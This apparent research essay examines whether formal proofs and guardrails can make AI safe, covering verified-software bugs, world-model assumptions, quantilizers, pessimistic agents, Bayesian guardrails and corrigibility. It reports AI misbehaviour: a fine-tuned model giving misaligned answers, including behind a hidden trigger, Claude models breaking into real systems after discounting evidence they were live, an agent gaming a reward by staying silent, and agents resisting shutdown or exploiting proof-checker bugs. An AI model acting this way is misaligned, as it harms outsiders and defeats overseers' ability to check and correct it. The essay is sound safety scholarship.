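| Unverified code linking the program to the network, the disk and its users | 11 | The code assumed that a user's whole request would arrive in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that a program had passed when the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not forbid carrying out the same request twice |
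| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules by which the computers coordinate, and they were the part the developers had proved correct. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature, unverified systems and found many in the protocols. So verification seems to have worked very well on the parts it covered.

The other bugs came from false assumptions. Chapar's algorithm assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the code around it sent messages in a way that could lose or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, and a lost one could leave users with out-of-date results indefinitely. Verdi crashed when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because nobody had reasoned about how much memory it would take to catch up. Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang.

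People can disagree even about a short technical requirement, as they did over IronFleet's specification. The program discarded repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that it no longer did, and the altered program still passed verification. If a request meant "pay £100", the altered server could pay twice. The developers replied that they had known about this and that the standard they were proving, as they understood it, did not require the program to discard repeats. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because most applications would expect that protection.

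Three research prototypes are a small sample, but other verified software shows the same pattern. According to Paulson, developers still test seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). They test the parts that the proof takes for granted, how fast the kernel runs, and whether its interface is what they intended. CompCert is a verified compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip. Testers spent about six years of processor time feeding it random programs and could not make its later versions produce wrong code, though they made every other compiler they tried do so. They found two kinds of error in earlier versions. Some were in a part that nobody had verified, and one was a small gap between the world model and the world, where the description of the chip omitted the maximum size of a number.

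A recent example involves Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote a file-compression library in about two months. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte returns the original exactly (Liang, 2026, *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*). Liang reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the library. The runs did find a bug in an unverified part of the library, which could let an attacker stall the program, and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) identifies the runtime bug as a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error that attackers often exploit.

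Developers of verified software at least know where to look for bugs. In the distributed systems, the bugs were in only a few hundred lines of code and specifications, and Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16. An AI agent with internet access deals with the outside world in almost everything it does, so testing would have to cover a much wider range of assumptions about people, companies and other software.

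### What guaranteed safe AI would certify

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, which combines a specification, a world model and a verifier. They recognize that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world model. They aim for a statement such as "if this world model is right, the chance that the system causes one of these harms in a year is below one in a million". Tegmark and Omohundro want to go further and build proof into the infrastructure. AI would extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached, and secure hardware would run only code that had the required proof.

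A world model can set limits on what could happen instead of predicting exactly what will, and a proof then covers everything within those limits. Suppose a controller fills a 1,000-litre tank. In the world model, water flows in at between 0 and 10 litres per second, in any pattern, and the valve takes at most 5 seconds to close. If the controller starts to close the valve when the tank holds 900 litres, at most 50 more litres can enter, so the tank never overflows. The proof covers every pattern of flow within those limits, including patterns no engineer thought of. But if a burst main pushes in 25 litres per second, the flow is outside the limits, and the tank could receive 125 more litres and overflow.

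A proof can cover an event nobody foresaw if it stays within limits the designers set. They can set these limits wider than they expect to need. If they allow for a flow of 30 litres per second and start closing the valve at 800 litres, the burst main does no harm.

The chance that the model is wrong can easily matter more than the figure on the certificate. The true probability of failure is

The overall chance of failure is (chance the model is right × chance of failure if it is right) + (chance the model is wrong × chance of failure if it is wrong).

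Suppose a proof certifies that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion per year. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, and a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about one in a thousand per year, a million times the certified figure. A stricter proof would barely lower the overall risk. Designers can reduce the risk from omissions by including several rival hypotheses in the world model, but they still have to allow for all of those hypotheses being wrong.

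In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that world models will be good enough for the threats that people worry about most. To prove that a new virus could not harm anyone, for example, a verifier would need a model of the human body far beyond present biology, along with measurements that nobody could take. Dickson does not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon. A proof about a physical device also applies only while the device matches its description. Users can check a proof about software on their own computers, but they have to inspect a physical device, perhaps repeatedly, to know that a proof applies to it. Großmann likewise calls a sufficiently accurate world model a strong assumption in open and changing environments.

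Nora Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann gives essentially the same answer as Barwise, that engineers already rely on guarantees relative to a model, and that the model has to be conservative about the danger in question but need not describe the whole world. For example, a bridge designer chooses a load heavier than any they expect and shows that the bridge can bear it, without having to predict the traffic.

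This is a good answer for bridges and tanks. Elsewhere, how well it works depends on whether a limit can be wide enough to be safe and still leave the system useful. Suppose the harm is that an AI system talks somebody into a disastrous decision. A world model certain to cover this harm would have to include the possibility that any message might persuade any reader of anything, so the verifier would have to reject every message. A model that let the verifier accept some messages would need an account of which messages persuade whom, and nobody has one that could support a proof. Dickson's objection is strongest for harms of this kind, which depend on human minds or poorly understood biology.

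### When proofs become easy to find

AI has made another objection much weaker, that proofs take far too much skilled work. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) how an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximation, and supplied a version that Lean could check. Anthropic has produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, which runs to 13 million lines according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

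The statement of Fermat's last theorem, by contrast, takes one line. Anyone who knows some algebra can read it and agree that it says what it should, so nobody needs to read the 13 million lines. There is no statement of "this agent will not harm anyone" that is as short and easy to check. An AI system that could prove anything provable would still need people to tell it what to prove, or to judge whether a specification it wrote was the right one.

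Work on software already divides the labour this way. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a method for verifying cryptographic code in real use. One set of tools translates the code into Lean, libraries of specifications define what the code should compute, and AI provers find the proofs. The method suits cryptography because mathematicians have already defined the functions precisely.

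A proof also depends on the program that checks it, which can have bugs. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted the disproof because of a bug, as did a separately written checker, Nanoda. Another programmer traced the problem within three days. Trail of Bits, a security company, later used a Lean bug to get a very short bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem accepted, and Lean's developers have written a fix. People can repair such bugs, which are no reason to doubt ordinary proofs. The bugs matter more if the proof comes from an AI system that people do not trust, because the system might find a bug in the checker before anyone else does.

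The same progress has changed the best-funded attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, explains that frontier AI had advanced so fast that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems to use its tools. It would instead broaden the tools so that the next generation of AI could use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes an open-source toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" would produce formally verified products, along with research on how to model more kinds of system and express what safety means for them. By 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was concentrating on this toolkit and on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple had decided to become a technical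 adviser.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because many of its requirements concern what a program does inside a computer. Success there would show that people can produce many proofs with little effort, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone can write a world model for an agent that deals with the public.

### Does safety need a list that nobody can write?

Jasper Yao thinks the difficulty of writing specifications makes safe machine learning impossible. *The Alignment Trap* calls this the Enumeration Paradox and argues as follows:

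1. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour.
2. To teach a system a safety rule, they must give it examples that mark out the rule's boundaries in every context.
3. To produce those examples, they must already know the rule in every context.
4. So they need the very list whose absence made them turn to machine learning.

Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible".

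The third step is doubtful. People can often judge examples without being able to state the rule behind them. Most English speakers can tell that "the big red bus" sounds right and "the red big bus" does not, but few could say why. Nobody has written down a complete grammar of English, yet language models learned to write grammatical English from examples. If the paradox were sound, it would seem to rule out such learning too.

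Yao could answer that language models sometimes make mistakes, and that the paradox is about perfection. Examples alone can't prove a system perfectly safe, as Agarwal's two thresholds illustrate. But a learned system could still be perfectly safe, and somebody might prove it by analysing the finished network.

The paradox also treats the rules for doing a task well and the rules for doing it safely as one list. Programmers use machine learning to find good moves in the board game Go because nobody can write down what makes a move good. But the rules about which moves are legal fit on a page, and a few lines of ordinary code can block illegal moves. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 were learned systems for a safety-critical task, and people could write down precise requirements for them. This counts against Yao's claim that no AI system can be "safety-critical"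 in the engineering sense because engineers would have to list all its possible failures. Yao's argument is stronger for rules like "avoid harm", which take as much judgement to apply as the task itself.

Yao offers five mathematical results as confirmation of the paradox. One is the claim that robustly safe networks have measure zero among all possible networks, so a randomly chosen network would have no chance of being safe. Yao argues that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but that is true only of a network with no safety margin. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, receives a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs w × x. If the network is safe when its output never exceeds 1, then every w up to 1 is safe, and the safe networks fill half the number line.

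Yao's own experiment supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of hazard below 1%, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none. Policies that safe may well be rare, and a 1% chance of a hazard is far from perfect. But training does not pick policies at random, so their rarity is weak evidence about whether developers can find one.

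### The cost of agreeing about everything

Aran Nayebi examines a similar worry more carefully by asking how much information people and AI systems would have to exchange to reach agreement. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs and talk until they roughly agree about M objectives. Each objective depends on which of D possible states the world is in. The agents succeed if, with high probability, their expectations for every objective differ by no more than a small amount ε.

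Nayebi proves that even perfectly rational, fully cooperative agents with unlimited computing power sometimes need to exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

The minimum is the number of objectives, times the square of the number of agents, times a term that rises slowly as the agents must agree more closely. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable.

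The formula alone doesn't quite show that. For one person and one AI system with ten objectives and a tolerance of one in a thousand, it gives a minimum of about 400 bits, ignoring a constant factor. With a million objectives, the minimum is about 40 million bits, about the size of a large digital photograph. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, as in Nayebi's worst case, which has a separate objective for every state of the world.

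The number of states is a bigger problem. Under what Nayebi considers natural assumptions about how the agents communicate, the minimum becomes proportional to M × N² × D, where D is the number of states. If a state consists of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 10³⁰ states. For agents with limited computing power, which have to learn about the world by sampling it, the number of steps can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter. If it grew as eᴰ, even 100 states would require about 10⁴³ steps. Nayebi infers that in large environments, AI systems will always have some way to earn reward by doing things people do not want, because there are too many rare cases to check them all.

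These are worst-case results, like the ones about the difficulty of verification. They apply when the objectives have no pattern that would let agreement about one state carry over to others. Human values do have such patterns. For example, someone who objects to theft in London doesn't need to be asked separately about theft in Leeds. Also, D counts only the distinctions that matter to the objectives. A rule about whether anybody has disabled a system's off switch depends on far fewer distinctions than a rule about human flourishing. Nayebi therefore recommends small sets of objectives and a focus on the states where mistakes are most dangerous.

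If anything, the model is too optimistic about unforeseen failures, because its agents already know all the possible states and only need time to discuss them. The officers at Thule did not have the moon on their list, so working through the list faster would not have led them to it.

### Two failures that people did not foresee

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this, and neither did a model trained on the same code in examples where the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers had not expected the result.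 They also trained a model that gave such answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

The assumption that narrow training has narrow effects failed here. A developer who relied on it might test the model's code again after the training and leave its other behaviour unchecked. A proof about the original model would not have helped, because the training changed the weights. But if a verifier could have checked the retrained model directly against a specification that forbade it to advocate harming people, the attempt at a proof would have failed, and the developers would have known that something was wrong. They would not have needed to foresee the cause, because such a specification forbids the harmful behaviour whatever produces it.

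In the second case, even such a proof could have failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

Here the world model was false. Breaking into a simulated computer harms nobody, so a verifier that assumed the environment was simulated could have proved that nothing the models did would harm an outsider. The proof would have been valid, but only for a test environment that did not exist. Smith describes the opposite mistake. An operator loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack onto a computer that then went into live service, and for some tense moments people mistook the simulation for a real attack.

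A wider proof could have covered the network settings, with the aim of showing that no message could leave the test environment. Attempting it would have exposed the configuration error, provided that somebody had thought to include the settings and had described them accurately. Each such extension proves something that was previously assumed, but the new proof rests on other assumptions, such as that nobody changes the settings afterwards.

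The models had some evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found that they had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. It did not find that they had tried to conceal anything. An agent could have avoided the harm by stopping when the evidence contradicted what its testers had told it, even though nobody had foreseen the error that put it online.

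## Can harm be bounded without listing the ways it could happen?

An agent that stops or asks for help in unfamiliar circumstances can avoid some harms that nobody has listed. Several researchers have proved theorems based on this idea and related ones. Each theorem relies on something that people can trust, such as a record of normal human behavior or a person to ask, instead of a list of possible disasters.

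### Choosing at random from the better options

A system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market might crash the market if that paid best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses this example to introduce the quantilizer, a system proposed by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, that does not always pick the action with the highest expected utility. It starts from a base distribution, which gives every possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability.

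Suppose there are a million equally likely trading plans, and one of them would crash the market in a way nobody has thought of. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 plans with the highest expected profit. If the harmful plan is the most profitable, a system that maximised profit would always pick it, but the quantilizer has only a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so.

The general proof is short. If P(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer takes that action with a probability Q(a) of at most P(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any measure of harm that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

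Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. If the people it imitates cause some disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. The proof never uses what c measures, so the bound holds for harms that no one has a name for. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility.

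The bound is useful only for harms that are rare in the base distribution. Suppose nurses skip washing their hands on 2% of their rounds, and that this saves time. A quantilizer that picks from the fastest 1% of rounds could skip handwashing every time without violating the bound, since 100 times 2% is more than 100%.

Quantilizing is easy to approximate if q is not too small. Anyone with a good imitator of people can draw 100 actions from it and take the highest-scoring one. An action can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its probability of being chosen is at most 100 times its probability in a single draw. With q at one in a billion, this method would take about a billion samples. According to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

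### What repetition does to the bound

The bound of one in 10,000 applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 independent choices and each has that chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The people it imitates would have a 1% chance over the same number of choices.

The guarantee is weaker when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and a person takes each with probability 1/100. The person would cause the disaster about once in a million attempts. But if all three actions score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take each of them with certainty. Over n choices in a row, a quantilizer can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as the person to cause harm, compared with 1/q times for a single choice.

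Designers can avoid this by having the system quantilize once, over complete plans, but they lose much of the benefit. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions whose payoffs follow the same normal distribution. Picking from the best 1% at each decision raises the average payoff by about 2.67 standard deviations, while picking from the best 1% of complete plans raises it by only 0.27, because the good and bad decisions within a plan mostly cancel out.

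Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions in an environment with finitely many states. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so computing power need not be the obstacle in this setting. But the paper assumes that the costs are independent, and a disaster built up over three steps would seem to violate that assumption.

### An agent that respects precedent

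*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent has a large collection of world models, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get. It gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule on new evidence. To act, it takes the models with the most weight, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It scores each plan by the reward predicted by whichever of these models is worst for that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

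An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action for it. It always defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero reward. Otherwise, the more reward it estimates the mentor could add, the more likely it is to defer.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of ½. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

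Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Take any such event, for example the deletion of a hospital's records. The probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior weight of an imaginary twin of the real world. The twin is identical to the real world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero for ever.

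The proof works because the agent can't distinguish the twin from reality by anything it observes before the event. If β is close enough to 1, the twin will very probably stay among the models the agent considers. Any action that brings about the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or leaves the decision to its mentor. The collection contains a twin for every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, so the designers don't have to name the event. But they must include an accurate model of the real world in the collection, and real rewards must stay above some positive minimum.

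The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the model of the real world has a prior weight of one in 1,000, and its twin weighs a million times less because it takes about 20 extra bits to describe the event. To keep the chance of causing the event below 1%, 1 − β must be less than one in 100 billion. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise the weight of the real-world model, but the twin will still weigh a million times less.

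If designers cannot name an event, they cannot work out the weight of its twin. For each event, some β is high enough, but the theorem does not provide a single β that is high enough for all events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown catastrophe will also avoid many harmless new actions, such as writing to a new customer, until its mentor has tried them. If the mentor causes the catastrophe, the theorem no longer covers a repeat.

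Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only if its collection of models is very simple. They hope that approximations of the agent will keep some of its caution.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not help

The difficulty of ruling out a twin can also make an agent less safe. Kwa and colleagues show that penalising a chatbot's KL divergence from its base model, which imitates human writing, may fail if errors in the reward have heavy tails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different problem, which arises even with an ideal Bayesian imitator of people who would never do the harmful thing.

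One hypothesis is that the people being imitated behave normally until some event happens, then do whatever earns the most reward. If the event never occurred in the training data, the data provide no evidence against this hypothesis. The imitator must therefore give it some weight, and an agent can wait for the event and then act as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis takes 30 more bits to describe than normal human behaviour, switching to the behaviour it predicts adds at most about 21 nats to the divergence, however long the agent runs afterwards.

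More training data helps very little, because some other simple event will still be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

A quantilizer is safer than an agent with the same KL limit, because it separately limits how much more likely each action can become. In the stock-market example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 and crashes the market at most once in 10,000 choices. Another agent with the same divergence could crash it 38% of the time. But a quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If that distribution comes from an imitator that has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something people would never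 do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do it 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to write a teacher's half of a conversation while Mixtral, a language model, wrote the student's half. They rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation. With the limit at 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply half the maximum score. With the limit at 10, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated Mixtral's original teacher above the agent with the higher limit in 89% of comparisons.

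Making a behaviour certain takes a divergence of about 10 if the base model produces it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent throughout a conversation even that often. They infer that Mixtral overestimates how likely people are to behave in this simple way, and that the agent exploited the error. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and staying silent after that added little, so the agent did not talk more in longer conversations with the same total limit.

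Silence is rude but not catastrophic, and the experiment did not test the claim that the best ways to earn reward are simple to describe. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, but it shows that better imitation alone would not make the KL limit safe.

One proposal is a pessimistic imitator, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person it imitates assigns to that action. Suppose one model of a driver assigns 70% to braking and 30% to steering, and another assigns 50% to braking, 30% to steering and 20% to accelerating. The pessimistic imitator brakes 50% of the time, steers 30% of the time, never accelerates, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

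If one of the plausible models of the driver is accurate, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the driver does. A system that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays within that divergence of the driver. Using the imitator would also restore a quantilizer's guarantee relative to real people. The imitator requests help less and less often over time, but may never stop. The proven limit on its requests would allow about 2,000 in the first million steps. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues call for a major industry effort to do so.

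### Listening to the most worried theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes. They consider a set of theories about the world that all fit the evidence, one of which is true. A guardrail that follows the majority of these theories may reject the true one's estimate of harm, but a guardrail that always uses the highest estimate from any of them can never underestimate the true risk.

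In practice some theories are far more plausible than others, so the guardrail considers only those with enough weight. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Weight of theory | Chance of harm according to it | Kept if α = 0.05? | Kept if α = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
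| 60% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 40% | Yes | No |

The weighted average risk is 4.4%, so a guardrail that used the average and rejected anything above 5% would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail estimates the risk at 40% and rejects the action. With α = 0.2, it drops the third theory, estimates the risk at 1% and allows the action. If the third theory is true, the actual risk is 40 times that estimate.

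Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action. To be 99% sure of this when the true theory has a prior weight of one in 1,000, α must be below one in 100,000. The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. At Thule, a guardrail whose theories all left out the moon could have underestimated the risk of a false alarm no matter how small α was.

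The guardrail also needs a source of data about what counts as harm, though developers don't have to define harm formally. Bengio and colleagues leave the construction of this source to future work. The data may fit two theories equally well, one about when harm occurs and one about when somebody records that harm has occurred. The theories make the same predictions until the recording goes wrong, for instance because an agent has tampered with it, and from then on the evidence favours the wrong theory. But if α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until then, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

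One test of the guardrail used a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, each of which pays a random reward, but a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every choice, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did roughly as well as one that averaged the theories.

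Even a guardrail based on the true theory often let the agent die when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because the risks added up over as many as 25 actions.

The game has at most 1,024 theories, so a computer can check them all. For realistic sets of theories, Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the weights and search for worrying theories. The proof would have to allow for errors in those estimates, including any that the agent proposing the actions had learned to exploit.

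### Five objectives in order of priority

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. A corrigible system doesn't need a list of possible harms if people can recognise harm and stop it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent which simply maximises reward may not be corrigible, since it may resist being switched off or tamper with its reward. Nayebi's alternative is an agent with five objectives, in order of priority:

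1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on these objectives, with weights that prevent it from trading a higher priority for lower ones. Suppose the weights are 100, 50, 30, 20 and 1, and the score for the task lies between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 200 points, because its score on the first objective falls from 1 to −1. It could gain at most 60 + 20 + 2 = 82 points on truthfulness, side effects and the task together, so it waits. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that maximises this total always waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth, and does the task as well as it can within those limits.

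An agent that waits for people to decide can still cause harm. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, for instance if people approve the wrong things. The agent benefits people on average if they switch it off whenever the evidence suggests that this would be better than letting it act, but they may not switch it off if they haven't foreseen the danger.

A real agent would have to learn its five scores from data, and would do so imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes an avoidable side effect is at most a constant times the total error in learning and planning. With the weights above and a plausible choice for the smallest side effect that counts, the constant is about 0.5, so a total error of 0.01 would limit the probability of failure to about 0.5%.

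The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. A truthfulness score could be almost perfect on average but badly wrong in one situation that nobody foresaw or tested, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing useful.

The version for several rounds also assumes that the agent passes its objectives on to any agents it creates. Whatever the weights, the theorem's conditions can hold only if the agent's discount factor is below one ninth, meaning that a reward in the next round counts less than one ninth as much as the same reward now. This is because the margin that protects the fourth objective is smaller than that objective's weight, while the possible gain from later rounds grows with the sum of all the weights, which is more than four times the fourth objective's weight. An agent that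 satisfies the conditions therefore gives almost no importance to anything beyond the next round or two.

The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round. For ten rounds, it is over 400 million times the bound for one round with the same errors and weights. The agent may fail far less often than the bound allows, but the theorem soon stops ruling failure out. Another result bounds the chance that people gradually lose control of an agent that otherwise behaves well, but over ten rounds that bound is about 95%.

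### Certificates for a short time

Attackers might also alter the agent. Nayebi uses the halting problem, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, to show that no algorithm can tell for every altered agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi therefore suggests checking agents over a limited number of steps and repeating the check. A verifier could do this using cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the agent passed, not its weights or its users' data.

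According to Nayebi's theorem, a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether an agent's chance of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. This is almost certainly too strong as stated, for much the same reason that Yao found perfect safety hard to verify. An agent could receive 100 random bits and disable its off-switch only if those bits make a certain logical formula true. A fast algorithm that worked for all such agents would solve NP-complete problems quickly.

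Running the agent many times can support a weaker certificate. If an agent violates corrigibility at least once in 1,000 runs on average, 5,000 independent runs have a 99.3% chance of revealing a violation. But this check would almost certainly miss a violation that happens for only one combination of the 100 bits. It also cannot detect violations that happen only after the last step the verifier examines.

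### What each guarantee takes on trust

These guarantees would have applied differently to Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, in which a configuration error let models attack real computers that the testers thought were simulated.

| Approach | What people have to trust | What it might have done in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The base distribution | Broken in, as human testers would if they thought the targets were simulated |
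| Pessimistic agent | The mentor, and a prior that includes the real world | Left the first break-in to a mentor who thought it harmless |
| Bayesian guardrail | The data about harm, and a prior that includes the true theory | Blocked the break-in, if the theory that the targets were real had enough weight |
| Nayebi's agent | Five accurate scores, and the person with the off-switch | Asked for approval from someone who thought the break-in harmless |

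The quantilizer, the pessimistic agent and Nayebi's agent would all have relied on people who shared the false belief. Nayebi's agent would at least have let them switch it off once they noticed the mistake. The Bayesian guardrail could have prevented the harm without anyone noticing the mistake, because it would have used the theory that predicted the most harm.

The guardrail would probably also have blocked break-ins during tests that really were simulated, since the models often couldn't have ruled out that the targets were real. To run such tests, the testers would have had to give the guardrail good evidence that the network was sealed. They might have found the configuration error while gathering that evidence.

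## Can an AI system keep itself and its successors aligned?

If designers cannot foresee every failure, an AI system might help them find and fix what they missed. The first version would not have to be perfect, only good enough to help improve the next one. But a system that can correct its own aims, or choose its successor's, can also make them worse.

Developers already have to decide how far to trust one generation of AI to build the next. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

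### A ravine or a balance beam

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible over time. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. An ordinary agent with distorted aims would build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent would try to give its successors the overseer's actual preferences, even if it slightly misunderstood them itself, because it could tell that the overseer would want the misunderstanding corrected.

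On this view, a small mistake by developers need not lead to disaster, because the process tends to correct it. Suppose each generation of AI adds one unit of error to the aims it inherits. Without correction, error that starts at zero reaches 100 units after 100 generations. If each generation first removes half of the error it inherits, error that starts at 8 units falls to about 2.2 after five generations and keeps falling toward 2.

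This works only while the systems stay corrigible. If they stop accepting correction once the error passes 10 units, a single large jump can end the process, and the chance that one has occurred grows with each generation. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would make it stop accepting correction. He wants developers to build systems so that the likely changes don't do this.

Christiano thinks it should be fairly easy to get close enough to corrigibility. A system doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. More capable systems should predict this better. Yudkowsky worries that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano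 replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it stops to reconsider. But he grants that corrigibility learned in training can itself fail in new situations, so it doesn't adequately protect against that sort of failure.

The essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* illustrates this weakness with shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks and the drag, but they have to promise their customer that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For AI, the lake represents the developer's tests. The storm represents the conditions the system faces after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

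Developers can often stop bad behaviour by training against examples of it, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. A helpful system would report any flaws it noticed, but it might miss the important ones, just as a person may never have considered a wish they had no chance of fulfilling.

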